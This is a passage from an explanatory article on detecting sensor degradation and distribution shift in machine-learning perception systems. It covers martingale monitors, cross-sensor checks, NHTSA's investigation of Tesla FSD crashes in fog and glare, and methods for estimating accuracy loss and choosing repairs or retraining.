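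Each correct prediction multiplies the stake by 1.46, so it needs at least 13 runs to reach 100. The average of 14.45 runs is close to that minimum, so the network must have recognized the evening images almost from the start, although the earliest ones look much like afternoon images to a person. In the noise test, the aircraft would have left the runway after about 105 runs, so an alarm after 15 leaves about 90 runs in which to act.

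The later study ran one monitor on the images and another on the aircraft's estimated position, to help identify the cause of a change. In a further set of trials, noise triggered the image monitor after 15.5 runs and the position monitor after 26.2. A new airport triggered the position monitor after 16.4 runs and the image monitor after 22.7. The expected monitor triggered first in every trial. A displaced camera might be harder to diagnose, because it would also change the estimated position and could look like a new airport.

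These tests were simulated, so they share the weakness of any simulated test. A real runway changes constantly as grass grows, paint fades and other aircraft park nearby, and a network trained to spot recent images may react to all of it. Luo and colleagues also ran one test on hardware, with a robot that floats over a smooth table and docks with a target. They changed the scene rather than the sensor, covering a little more of the target after each attempt. The alarm came at attempt 21 and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither of the other two monitors raised an alarm before the failure.

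The changes in these experiments were also much faster than wear. The image noise reached its maximum in 50 runs, whereas a camera may take thousands of trips to degrade. Under the formula for Mₙ, the stake grows in the long run only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If wear is so slow that the network identifies the recent image only 60% of the time, the stake shrinks and the alarm may never sound. Smaller bets would make the stake grow at 60%, but the alarm would then take about 230 runs to sound.

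The monitor also detects a change more slowly after a long quiet period, because the stake tends to fall while nothing is changing. After 100 quiet runs it is typically about six millionths, and the network would then need 44 correct predictions in a row to raise it to 100, instead of 13. This delay didn't appear in the noise test because the change began as soon as monitoring did. Engineers could stop the stake from falling below 1, which would turn the martingale into a kind of cumulative sum. But the chance of ever raising a false alarm would no longer be limited to 1%, so they would have to choose a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare.

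### Adapting to mild changes

A monitor that raises an alarm at every seasonal change will soon annoy its users. *WATCH* (2025) presents weighted conformal martingales, which adapt to mild changes in the distribution of inputs (covariate shift) and raise an alarm only if the shift is extreme or the relationship between inputs and correct outputs has changed.

The method runs two martingales. One tests only the inputs, and when its stake passes a set level, the main one begins to adapt. A classifier estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and the program weights the stored examples to match. For example, if night images made up 10% of the stored data and now make up 40% of new inputs, each stored night image counts four times as much and each day image two thirds as much. The program then ranks new examples against the weighted data. If only the share of night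 images has changed, the ranks look normal again and the main martingale's stake stops growing.

Weighting the stored data can't account for inputs that have no counterpart in it, so the main stake can keep growing until it triggers an alarm. To detect a change in the correct answers, the program also needs some correct answers collected during operation, such as occasional readings from an accurate thermometer. Without them, it can't distinguish a worn thermometer from a cooler machine, and it might adapt to the fault.

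### Checks between sensors

Sometimes no test on a sensor's readings can find a fault. If a machine runs 3 degrees hotter than before and its thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the readings look the same as they always did. A second sensor can reveal the error. Suppose two gauges measure the same pressure z, with offsets b₁ and b₂ and noise e₁ and e₂. Then

x₁ − x₂ = (z + b₁ + e₁) − (z + b₂ + e₂) = b₁ − b₂ + e₁ − e₂

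Subtracting one gauge's reading from the other's cancels out the pressure, so a lasting change in the difference suggests a problem with a gauge rather than a change in the process. This comparison can also detect much smaller drifts. If the pressure varies with a standard deviation of 10 and each gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing the averages of 100 old and 100 new readings from one gauge gives a standard error of 1.4. Engineers cannot reliably detect a drift of 0.5 that way. The average of 100 differences between the gauges has a standard error of only 0.07, about one-seventh of the drift.

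If two gauges disagree, either could be wrong, but with three, the odd one out is probably faulty. This check fails if all three drift together, which is quite likely for identical gauges of the same age in the same dirty air. A different type of sensor is better for comparison because it will probably wear differently.

Engineers can also compare a sensor's reading with a known physical quantity. An accelerometer at rest should measure gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and an empty scale should read zero. For a forward-facing camera, the edges of a straight, flat road should appear to meet at the same point in the image. If that point has been off to one side on every straight road for a week, the camera has probably turned on its mount. But a check at a single known value can miss a change in gain, as with the thermometer tested only at 20 degrees.

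*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists backup sensors among the remedies for sensor faults. It adds that backups don't help when the scene itself is unfamiliar, as with an overturned lorry, because a second camera sends the model the same scene.

### Detectors tested for cars

A project funded by the US Department of Transportation tried to detect degraded sensors automatically (Darab and Witcher, 2023, *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems*). The team re-created 100 real crashes and near-crashes in simulation and varied them to produce over 1,000 events. They measured how a real lidar and radar responded on a test track, including in rain, and used the results to degrade the simulated signals. A program turned each signal into a picture of its frequencies over time, and an image-recognition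 network classified the picture as normal noise or degradation.

The network was right 70.37% of the time on the validation data. Half of the data set was normal and half degraded, so guessing would give about 50%. If the network is equally accurate on both kinds of signal and 1% of trips involve a degraded sensor, then in 10,000 trips it would catch about 70 of the 100 degraded ones and raise nearly 3,000 false alarms. The team also played back 44 events to test how quickly the network reacted, but stopped there because it performed so poorly. They concluded that a detector needs to respond in less than a second.

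The 70% figure is based on degradation from rain, which is temporary, and from imitations of hacking, so the study doesn't measure how well the network would detect sensor wear.

The same project also used a second network to reconstruct the car's path from its motion sensors, and a program compared this path with the one from GPS. The comparison could not reveal GPS errors caused by rain, because the network's own errors were at least as large. It worked better when the GPS position wandered at random, because the GPS direction of travel then fluctuated in a way that did not match the motion sensor data. The program caught 16 of 20 such cases when it waited five seconds to confirm the disagreement. With a three-second wait, it caught the same share but produced more false alarms.

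Cars on sale today also run checks on their own sensors. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues tested three production cars with panels in front of the radar. Some panels carried epoxy or body filler to imitate the lasting changes left by bad repairs, while others carried material such as spruce needles, a temporary impairment.

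In one car, several of the panels disabled the collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Steel-reinforced epoxy did so even at its lightest level. When the researchers fitted the heaviest version to see whether the car would report a fault, it took about three more test runs, or roughly 15 minutes, to do so. Another car displayed warnings, although its braking still worked. The third never displayed a warning, and its braking worked with every panel. It may not have detected the panels, or it may have detected them and still had enough information from the radar and camera to brake.

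## What happened when Tesla's cameras lost visibility?

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras' view. All three are temporary impairments, not sensor wear.

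### Removing the radar

Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

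Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the decision. He wrote that the cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. He conceded that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time, which Electrek disputes.

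Removing the radar also removed a way to check the cameras. Glare doesn't affect radar, and radio waves pass through fog and dust much more easily than light does. A car with only cameras has to detect poor visibility from the degraded images, and fog degrades the images from every camera facing it.

### Nine crashes

The fatal crash in the investigation happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

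NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes and an estimated 2.41 million vehicles with FSD. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

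On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency's table also lists two incidents with injuries but only one injured person, without explaining the difference. NHTSA's 2026 summary opening the engineering analysis adds six more recent incidents that may be related.

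NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency learned of some of these crashes from Tesla's answers to it, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA changed its description of the suspected defect between the two stages. In 2024 it described the defect as FSD's failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described it as the system's failure to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The newer wording places more responsibility on the driver, who has to avoid the crash after the warning.

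Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a useful crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars have driven in fog or glare with FSD on. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

### Tesla's account

Tesla told NHTSA that the updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning would count as an effect even if the car still crashed, so the update would not necessarily have prevented all three. Tesla started work on the update the day after it reported the fatal crash, and its engineers may have had some of these crashes in mind. If so, the nine crashes are an easier test than new ones would be, much like testing a model on its own training examples.

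NHTSA has concerns about both the detection system Tesla first deployed and the updated version. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla went further on an earnings call in April 2025, when it said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If this means the network receives raw values from the camera's sensor instead of a finished image, it could preserve detail that image processing would discard, but it could not recover anything from a pixel that had reached its maximum value. It would probably help less in fog or dust, which block or scatter the light from a car ahead before it reaches the lens.

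In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for a technical description of photon counting, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. Tesla must also assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection.

Another request concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given to NHTSA. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, which would fit the title, but acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents.

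### Detection, warning and response

For a warning system to prevent a crash, the software has to recognize the impairment, the warning has to reach the driver in time, and the driver has to respond. Suppose the software recognizes 90% of serious impairments, gives a timely warning in 90% of those cases, and the driver responds properly to 90% of the timely warnings. All three steps then succeed in only about 73% of serious impairments (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

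NHTSA's finding concerns the first two steps, which can be hard to separate after a crash. If the driver got no alert until the last second, the software may have recognized the glare late, or it may have recognized it early and held back the alert. The July request therefore asks for several time intervals:

| From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|
| The obstruction first comes into view | The system recognizes reduced visibility | 7c |
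| The system recognizes reduced visibility | It decides whether to stay on or switch off | 7c |
| The system first detects reduced visibility | The driver receives an alert | 7c |
| The driver receives an alert | The system switches off | 7c |
| The last visibility alert | The crash | 9k |

The intervals in Request 7c describe how the system is supposed to behave in each condition, at each level of severity. Tesla must also list any braking or steering the car does before FSD switches off. Request 9k covers what happened in each crash.

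The delays matter because they all come out of the same few seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when glare hides a stopped vehicle at distance D, and the car can brake at a rate a. The time left for the driver to react is

D/v − v/(2a) − recognition time − alert delay

The first term is the time to reach the stopped vehicle at constant speed, and the second allows for the braking distance. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), with the stopped vehicle 250 metres ahead and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the first two terms give 10 − 2.1 = 7.9 seconds. If the system takes 2 seconds to recognize the glare and 1 second to issue an alert, the driver has 4.9 seconds to start braking. If recognition takes 6 seconds, the driver has 0.9 seconds, which is probably too little for somebody who wasn't expecting to brake.

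The interval in Request 9k could be misleading by itself because it starts at the last alert. If the car gave three alerts, 12, 6 and 1 seconds before a crash, the answer would be 1 second, although the driver had 12 seconds' notice. NHTSA also asks for the number of alerts, and for the vehicle's data logs and video, which should show when the first alert came.

The start of the first interval may be the hardest to determine, because someone has to decide when the glare or dust came into view, probably using footage from the same impaired cameras.

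### How sensitive should the detector be?

NHTSA also wants to know how the system detects an impairment, for example from confidence scores or by monitoring the sensor itself. Confidence scores alone may not reveal glare that hides a car completely, because the driving network can give a wrong output a high score.

The request names two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each one, Tesla must give the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It must also provide ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers the software. These questions about coverage concern the software that detects poor visibility, not the network that drives the car. NHTSA's documents do not attribute any of the crashes to gaps in the training data. The agency doesn't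 ask how many examples are real and how many are simulated, though the samples might reveal some of this.

Even with good training data, Tesla has to choose how strong the evidence of impairment must be before the software reacts. A low threshold produces alerts and sudden braking on clear roads, which annoys drivers and can cause rear-end collisions, but raising it makes the software miss more real impairments or detect them later. NHTSA has asked about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking, including whether it caused more missed detections. It has also asked for counts of correct, incorrect and missed detections for both versions of the software.

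### The driver's response

In its July letter, NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is easier to miss, especially for a driver who is looking at the road, but NHTSA hasn't concluded that the change contributed to any crash.

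Drivers may also be slower to respond if they think the system can handle fog. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

In an email in the investigation file, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, raised concerns that a new feature might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and rely on it too much. Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times.

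Tesla's cars have a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore interfere with the road-facing cameras and the driver monitoring at the same time, because it dazzles the cameras and gives the driver a reason to put on sunglasses.

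### Where the case stands

NHTSA originally wanted answers to all 24 requests by 12 August 2026. On 5 August, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them, and the agency agreed the next day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers postponed to 23 September included the crash data in Request 9, the photon-counting material and the "Radar Saves Us" material. The intervals in Request 7, the reasons for the yellow alert and the details of the training data were still due in August.

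In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis and listed no recall resulting from it. None of the documents described here contains a final finding from NHTSA, and its statements about the crashes remain concerns under investigation.

Tesla's position is known mainly through NHTSA's summaries. Shortly after the March upgrade, Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Tesla can request confidential treatment for its new answers too.

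### Crashes that may be missing

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) examined crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

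The most severe crashes may be especially likely to be missing from Tesla's data. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that a crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, leaving the automated reporting system with nothing. Police or news reports might still reveal such a crash, but they may not establish whether FSD was on or whether glare had affected the cameras.

### Other accidents

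A separate investigation by NHTSA covers 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by going through red lights. Fourteen of these were crashes. The incidents are evidence about poor visibility only if the agency finds that it played a part.

Digital Trends also describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway at night and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility was a cause. If the driver's account is true, even an early visual warning might not have helped.

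None of these investigations has established that a worn sensor or a model trained in simulation caused a crash. Wear would be hard to prove because a crash can itself scratch or break the lens. Investigators would need evidence of the camera's condition before the crash, and to show that the system would have avoided the crash with a camera in good condition.

NHTSA has asked for every vehicle's manufacture date and which ones crashed, so it could check whether older cars crash more often in glare. With only nine crashes, the difference would have to be very large to be distinguishable from chance. It might also have causes other than lens wear, since older cars can have different cameras and computers.

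## Is a detected change harmful, and what should follow?

A monitor can detect that a model's inputs have changed without showing whether the model now makes more mistakes. Engineers have to check this separately and then choose a response, which could range from cleaning a lens to stopping the system. The wrong choice can be expensive. For example, a new sensor won't help a model that fails because its surroundings have changed.

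### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

Suppose a temperature alarm goes off at readings above 80 degrees. The machine it monitors moves to a colder hall, where it runs between 30 and 50 degrees instead of between 60 and 90. The two ranges don't overlap, so almost any test will detect the change. But the new readings are all far below 80, so the alarm correctly stays off.

Suppose a machine's temperature is spread evenly between 79 and 81 degrees, and an alarm should sound above 80. If the thermometer starts to read half a degree low, the readings hardly change, but the alarm misses every true temperature between 80 and 80.5, which is half of the cases that need an alarm. The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm because accuracy falls only if more inputs end up where the model's answer is wrong.

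Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared monitors on 14 datasets with known shifts, using two tabular data models, TabPFN and TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares only inputs, not the correct answers, raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless shifts, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

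Nguyen and colleagues also give a reason why such false alarms are hard to avoid. Accuracy changes only when inputs become more or less common in the regions where the model is wrong. A monitor that compares inputs also reacts to changes in the regions where the model is right.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model is usually less confident when it is wrong, its confidence can be used to roughly estimate its accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simple way to do this, called average thresholded confidence.

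Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 labelled examples wrong, an error rate of 2%. Engineers find the confidence level that exactly 200 of the examples fall below, say 61%. These needn't be the same 200 that the model got wrong. In service, engineers count how many inputs fall below 61% confidence. If 4% do, they estimate an error rate of 4%.

In tests on image and text collections, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it can miss sensor wear completely. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees low and the machine's temperature is spread evenly, the number of readings close to 80, where the alarm is least confident, doesn't change, so the estimated error stays the same while the real error rises.

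### Why every estimate needs an assumption

More data would not solve this problem. Suppose half the pump bearings in the training data were cracked, and 90% of the cracked bearings and 20% of the uncracked ones vibrated strongly. A model that reports a crack whenever the vibration is strong is wrong for 15% of these bearings. In service, the share of strong readings rises from 55% to 76%, and nobody knows which bearings are cracked.

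If this is covariate shift, each kind of reading means what it did before. In the training data, 18.2% of strong readings came from sound bearings and 11.1% of weak ones came from cracked bearings, so

error = 0.76 × 18.2% + 0.24 × 11.1% = 16.5%

If it is label shift, cracks have become more common but cracked bearings vibrate as they always did. A cracked share of 80% would explain the new readings, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Then

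error = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The same readings can occur whether the model has got worse or better. A worn vibration gauge could also have caused the change, in which case the error could be almost any size.

Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with two bell curves, to illustrate a general result. Knowing the training distribution perfectly, and exactly how often each input occurs in service, is not enough to work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. That also requires assumptions that settle the right answers for the new inputs, and anyone who could make those assumptions would know enough to build the best possible classifier. The researchers note that their own method must therefore fail on some shifts.

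Engineers can sometimes justify assuming covariate shift for a physical sensor, for example when a bench test shows that a camera has become hazy but still points in the right direction. A change in the readings alone doesn't justify this assumption.

### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train two models on the same data and count how often their answers differ in service. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of inputs, at least one has an error rate of 5% or more. Agreement proves much less, because both models can make the same error. For example, two models that read the same worn thermometer can both miss overheating.

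*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes a disagreement monitor that provably detects a loss of accuracy, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

CALD, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues propose, needs only one model. A program briefly adjusts the model's output layers to try to keep its answers right on some labelled, familiar examples while changing its original answers on the new batch. If the new inputs resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict and the model does worse on the familiar examples. If the new inputs are very different, the model can change its answers on them with little drop in performance on the familiar examples. CALD raises an alarm when this drop is smaller than in 95% of trial runs on normal data.

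The table shows how often MMD and the TabICL version of CALD raised an alarm on eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD alarms | CALD alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue scans) | −8.9 | 100% | 100% |
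| CIFAR (small photographs) | −12.4 | 68% | 99% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% |
| Covertype (forest types) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

CALD is the better guide to harm here, but it still raised an alarm every time on two harmless shifts. Its performance also depends heavily on the model. With TabPFN, it detected the loss of accuracy on the tissue scans only 19% of the time. For these results, the team tuned one setting separately for each dataset using shifted data, which engineers would not have in advance. The team reports that a fixed setting worked about as well on average.

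### The suitability filter

Most monitors assume that nothing is wrong until the data show otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. The test returns "suitable" only if the evidence contradicts this assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The filter calculates twelve signals from the model's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. A formula fitted to labelled examples turns these signals into a probability that each answer is right. The average of these probabilities estimates the model's accuracy, and a statistical test compares the average for the new inputs with the average for the original test data.

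Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with the margin set at zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy on the new images was at least 3 percentage points lower, and the filter never classified the model as suitable. It made a few mistakes when the drop was smaller. The experiments all use one image collection and three trained copies of the model, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

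The filter's guarantee depends on how good its accuracy estimates are on the new data. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. If the margin is 2 points and the filter overestimates accuracy by 3 points on the new data only, the corrected margin is 2 − 3 = −1, so the estimate for the new data must be at least 1 point higher than for the old. The researchers also warn that the filter covers only covariate shift and checks average accuracy, which is not enough where a single mistake can be dangerous.

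### Labelling a random sample

Engineers who are collecting labels anyway can measure the error directly. Suppose the error rate was 2% and has risen to 4%. Among 400 randomly chosen cases, they should find about 16 errors instead of 8. The standard error of the count at the old rate is

√(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8

so 16 errors is nearly three standard errors above the old rate. If the rate were still 2%, a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time. The calculation needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and 400 labels are about as informative for a fleet that recorded ten million images as for one that recorded ten thousand.

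A single audit can still miss the change. If the engineers raise an alarm at 14 errors or more, they will get a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss a doubling of the error rate about a quarter of the time. Smaller audits are much less reliable. Four errors in 100 cases would be double the expected number, but four or more occur by chance about one time in seven.

An audit can also help locate the problem. In the earlier fleet, five cars in a hundred had badly worn cameras, so a random sample of 400 images would contain about 20 from those cars. At an error rate of 40%, those 20 images would account for about 8 of the 16 errors. Grouping the errors by car or by camera age would reveal the pattern. Engineers could also label extra images from old cameras, as long as they give those images less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

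The cases that engineers label have to be a random sample. If they label only the inputs that users complain about, the estimate will be too high, and they will never find mistakes that nobody noticed. The labels also have to come from an independent source, such as a clean camera or a lidar, because a person who looks at a hazy image from the suspect sensor may miss the same pedestrian that the model missed.

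### Alarms that go off only when error is too high

Repeated audits raise the same problem as any repeated test, because a false alarm becomes likely sooner or later. Podkopaev and Ramdas published a method in 2022 that limits this risk. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the rule as follows:

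raise an alarm if L > U + tolerance

U is a cautious upper limit on the error before deployment, and L is a cautious lower limit on the average error since then. If the old error was at most 2.5% and the tolerance is 2 points, the alarm goes off once the engineers can be confident that the average error since deployment exceeds 4.5%. A change in the inputs, however large, should not trigger the alarm if it leaves accuracy intact. The formula for L accounts for continuous checking.

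This requires a steady supply of labels, so Zhang and colleagues add automatic labels from a helper model and correct for its mistakes. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of 1,500 new images, judged by the helper's labels. On 100 images that also have true labels, its error is 6% by the helper's labels but 4% by the true ones. The helper's labels overstate the error by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5% − 2% = 3%. The estimate is right on average even if the helper is poor, but a good helper makes it more precise.

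In a test with gradually noisier images, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor, which received one true label per step, raised an alarm at about step 760. The original method raised one at step 800, so the monitor saved about 40 labels, a useful but modest gain. A monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the test. The researchers had accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter monitor would have been slower.

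Averaging the error over all the time since deployment causes another delay. Suppose the error is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 10%. The average takes another 100 days to reach 4%. If the jump came after only 30 days, it would take 10. Engineers can avoid this by averaging only recent results, but each average then uses fewer labels. Serious faults tend to show up sooner, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

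### Matching the response to the cause

Once engineers know that accuracy has fallen, they need to find the cause. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the data, because both can produce the same shift in a model's inputs. They propose reproducing both on older data with known answers. For example, engineers might find that heavier night traffic alone raises the error from 2% to 3%, and that adding the haze measured on the lenses raises it to 6%. Cleaning or replacing the lenses should then lower the error by about 3 percentage points. In experiments with real data and simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of both current accuracy and the gain from repair.

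*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* gives an idea of how much the choice of response can matter. It measured the mean squared error in a simulated aircraft's estimated position and heading after different responses, including "weighted retraining", which gives the newest examples more influence.

| Response | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.17 | 0.17 |
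| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Weighted retraining | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replacing the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |

Replacing the camera eliminated almost all of the error caused by noise but barely helped at the new airport. Retraining only halved the error from the noisy camera, probably because noise destroys detail that training cannot recover.

The study also compared this approach with a fixed schedule, in which engineers replaced the camera and retrained the model whether or not anything had changed. The fixed schedule led to between 3.5 and 5.6 crashes per 1,000 taxi runs, even when maintenance was twice as frequent as the changes, because a change could cause a crash before the next scheduled maintenance. Acting on alarms led to no crashes. In a simulation, though, replacing the camera only means removing the artificial noise, while a real replacement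 could differ from the original.

### Repairing the sensor or correcting its readings

If the sensor is at fault, fixing it is usually the best response, because this brings the readings back to what the model was trained on. A technician can recalibrate a sensor that still responds consistently, but has to replace one that is dead, stuck or very noisy. If engineers have retrained the model on readings from the worn sensor, they need to go back to the earlier version once the sensor is fixed.

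When nobody can reach the sensor, software can correct its readings instead. For a sensor with gain a and offset b,

corrected reading = (x − b) / a

The worn thermometer that read 77 degrees at a true temperature of 80 had a gain of 0.95 and an offset of 1, so the corrected reading is (77 − 1)/0.95 = 80. The correction also magnifies noise. If the gain has fallen to 0.5, dividing by it doubles the noise along with the signal, so a badly worn sensor still needs replacing. Engineers need a trustworthy second measurement to find the gain and offset, and they have to repeat it as the wear continues.

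### Retraining and automatic adaptation

Retraining suits a change in the world, such as a new airport or a new type of vehicle on the road. It can also help with a worn sensor that still provides enough information, especially if the new data come from sensors in many conditions, since one model may have to work across a whole fleet.

Retraining can't supply information that the sensor doesn't record. Huang and colleagues call this a sensing gap and treat it separately from differences that local data can repair. They cropped driving images and found that on turns, the car's position two seconds later lay outside the picture 79.7% of the time. In their tests on a real car, the factory camera did not meet the model's requirements, so they added another camera instead of collecting more data. They also treat delay as a separate problem. A driving model that missed its computing deadline collided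 on 80 to 90% of simulated routes, and retraining would not have made it faster.

Some systems adapt automatically without labels, as some drift-compensation methods for gas sensors do. A simple version subtracts the recent average from every reading. If a thermometer on a machine drifts 3 degrees low, the average drifts too, so the subtraction removes the error. But if the machine starts to run 3 degrees hotter, the subtraction also removes that change, and an alarm that uses the corrected readings may not go off when the machine overheats.

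Automatic adaptation can also hide a sensor that needs replacing. Suppose software amplifies a lidar's signal as its laser weakens. Detection stays good for a while, so nobody orders a new laser, and eventually the echoes become too weak to distinguish from noise. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording the size of the correction and requiring an inspection when it reaches a set limit. They should also compare the uncorrected readings with a fixed reference.

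Adaptation doesn't always improve accuracy either. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN designed to cope with drift. It was 1.4 percentage points less accurate on the shifted data than the ordinary version, averaged over their 14 datasets. They recommend running a detector alongside any such method, partly to find out when the adaptation itself is causing the problem. The detector has to account for changes to the model, so the monitor in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* estimates the error of the current, adapted model instead of the original.

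### Relying on another sensor

A car with cameras and lidar could keep going on its cameras if the lidar fails. Many perception networks can't, because they combine the two so closely that bad lidar data spoil the camera data too. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested several networks that merge both sources into a top-down map of the surroundings. Without lidar, most of them detected almost nothing, even though the cameras still worked.

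Their design, Grace-BEV, builds two maps from the camera images. One uses lidar data to judge distances and the other uses the images alone. A small network examines the lidar data and chooses a weight α between 0 and 1:

camera map = α × (map guided by lidar) + (1 − α) × (map from images alone)

Another component then adjusts the influence of the raw lidar data at each location. During training, a quarter of the examples lack lidar data and another quarter lack camera images, so the network learns to work with either one alone. The table gives mean average precision (here out of 100) for one network, BEVFusion-MIT, with and without the addition.

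| Condition | Ordinary network | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Lidar with only four beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| Lidar with a narrow field of view | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 63.6 |

Two other networks scored 34.2 and 34.7 without lidar, up from zero. Training the ordinary network with missing sensors, but without the new components, raised its score without lidar to only 12.1 and lowered its normal score to 56.1.

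Most of the gain comes from having a good camera-only map to fall back on. A separate detector that used only cameras scored 32.6, almost the same as Grace-BEV without lidar. It is less clear how much the adjustable weight helps. The average α fell from 0.81 with normal lidar data to about 0.49 with none, but fixing α at 0.5 gave a score of only 24.1. These figures are hard to reconcile, since without lidar data the small network cannot tell one scene from another and should output much the same weight every time.

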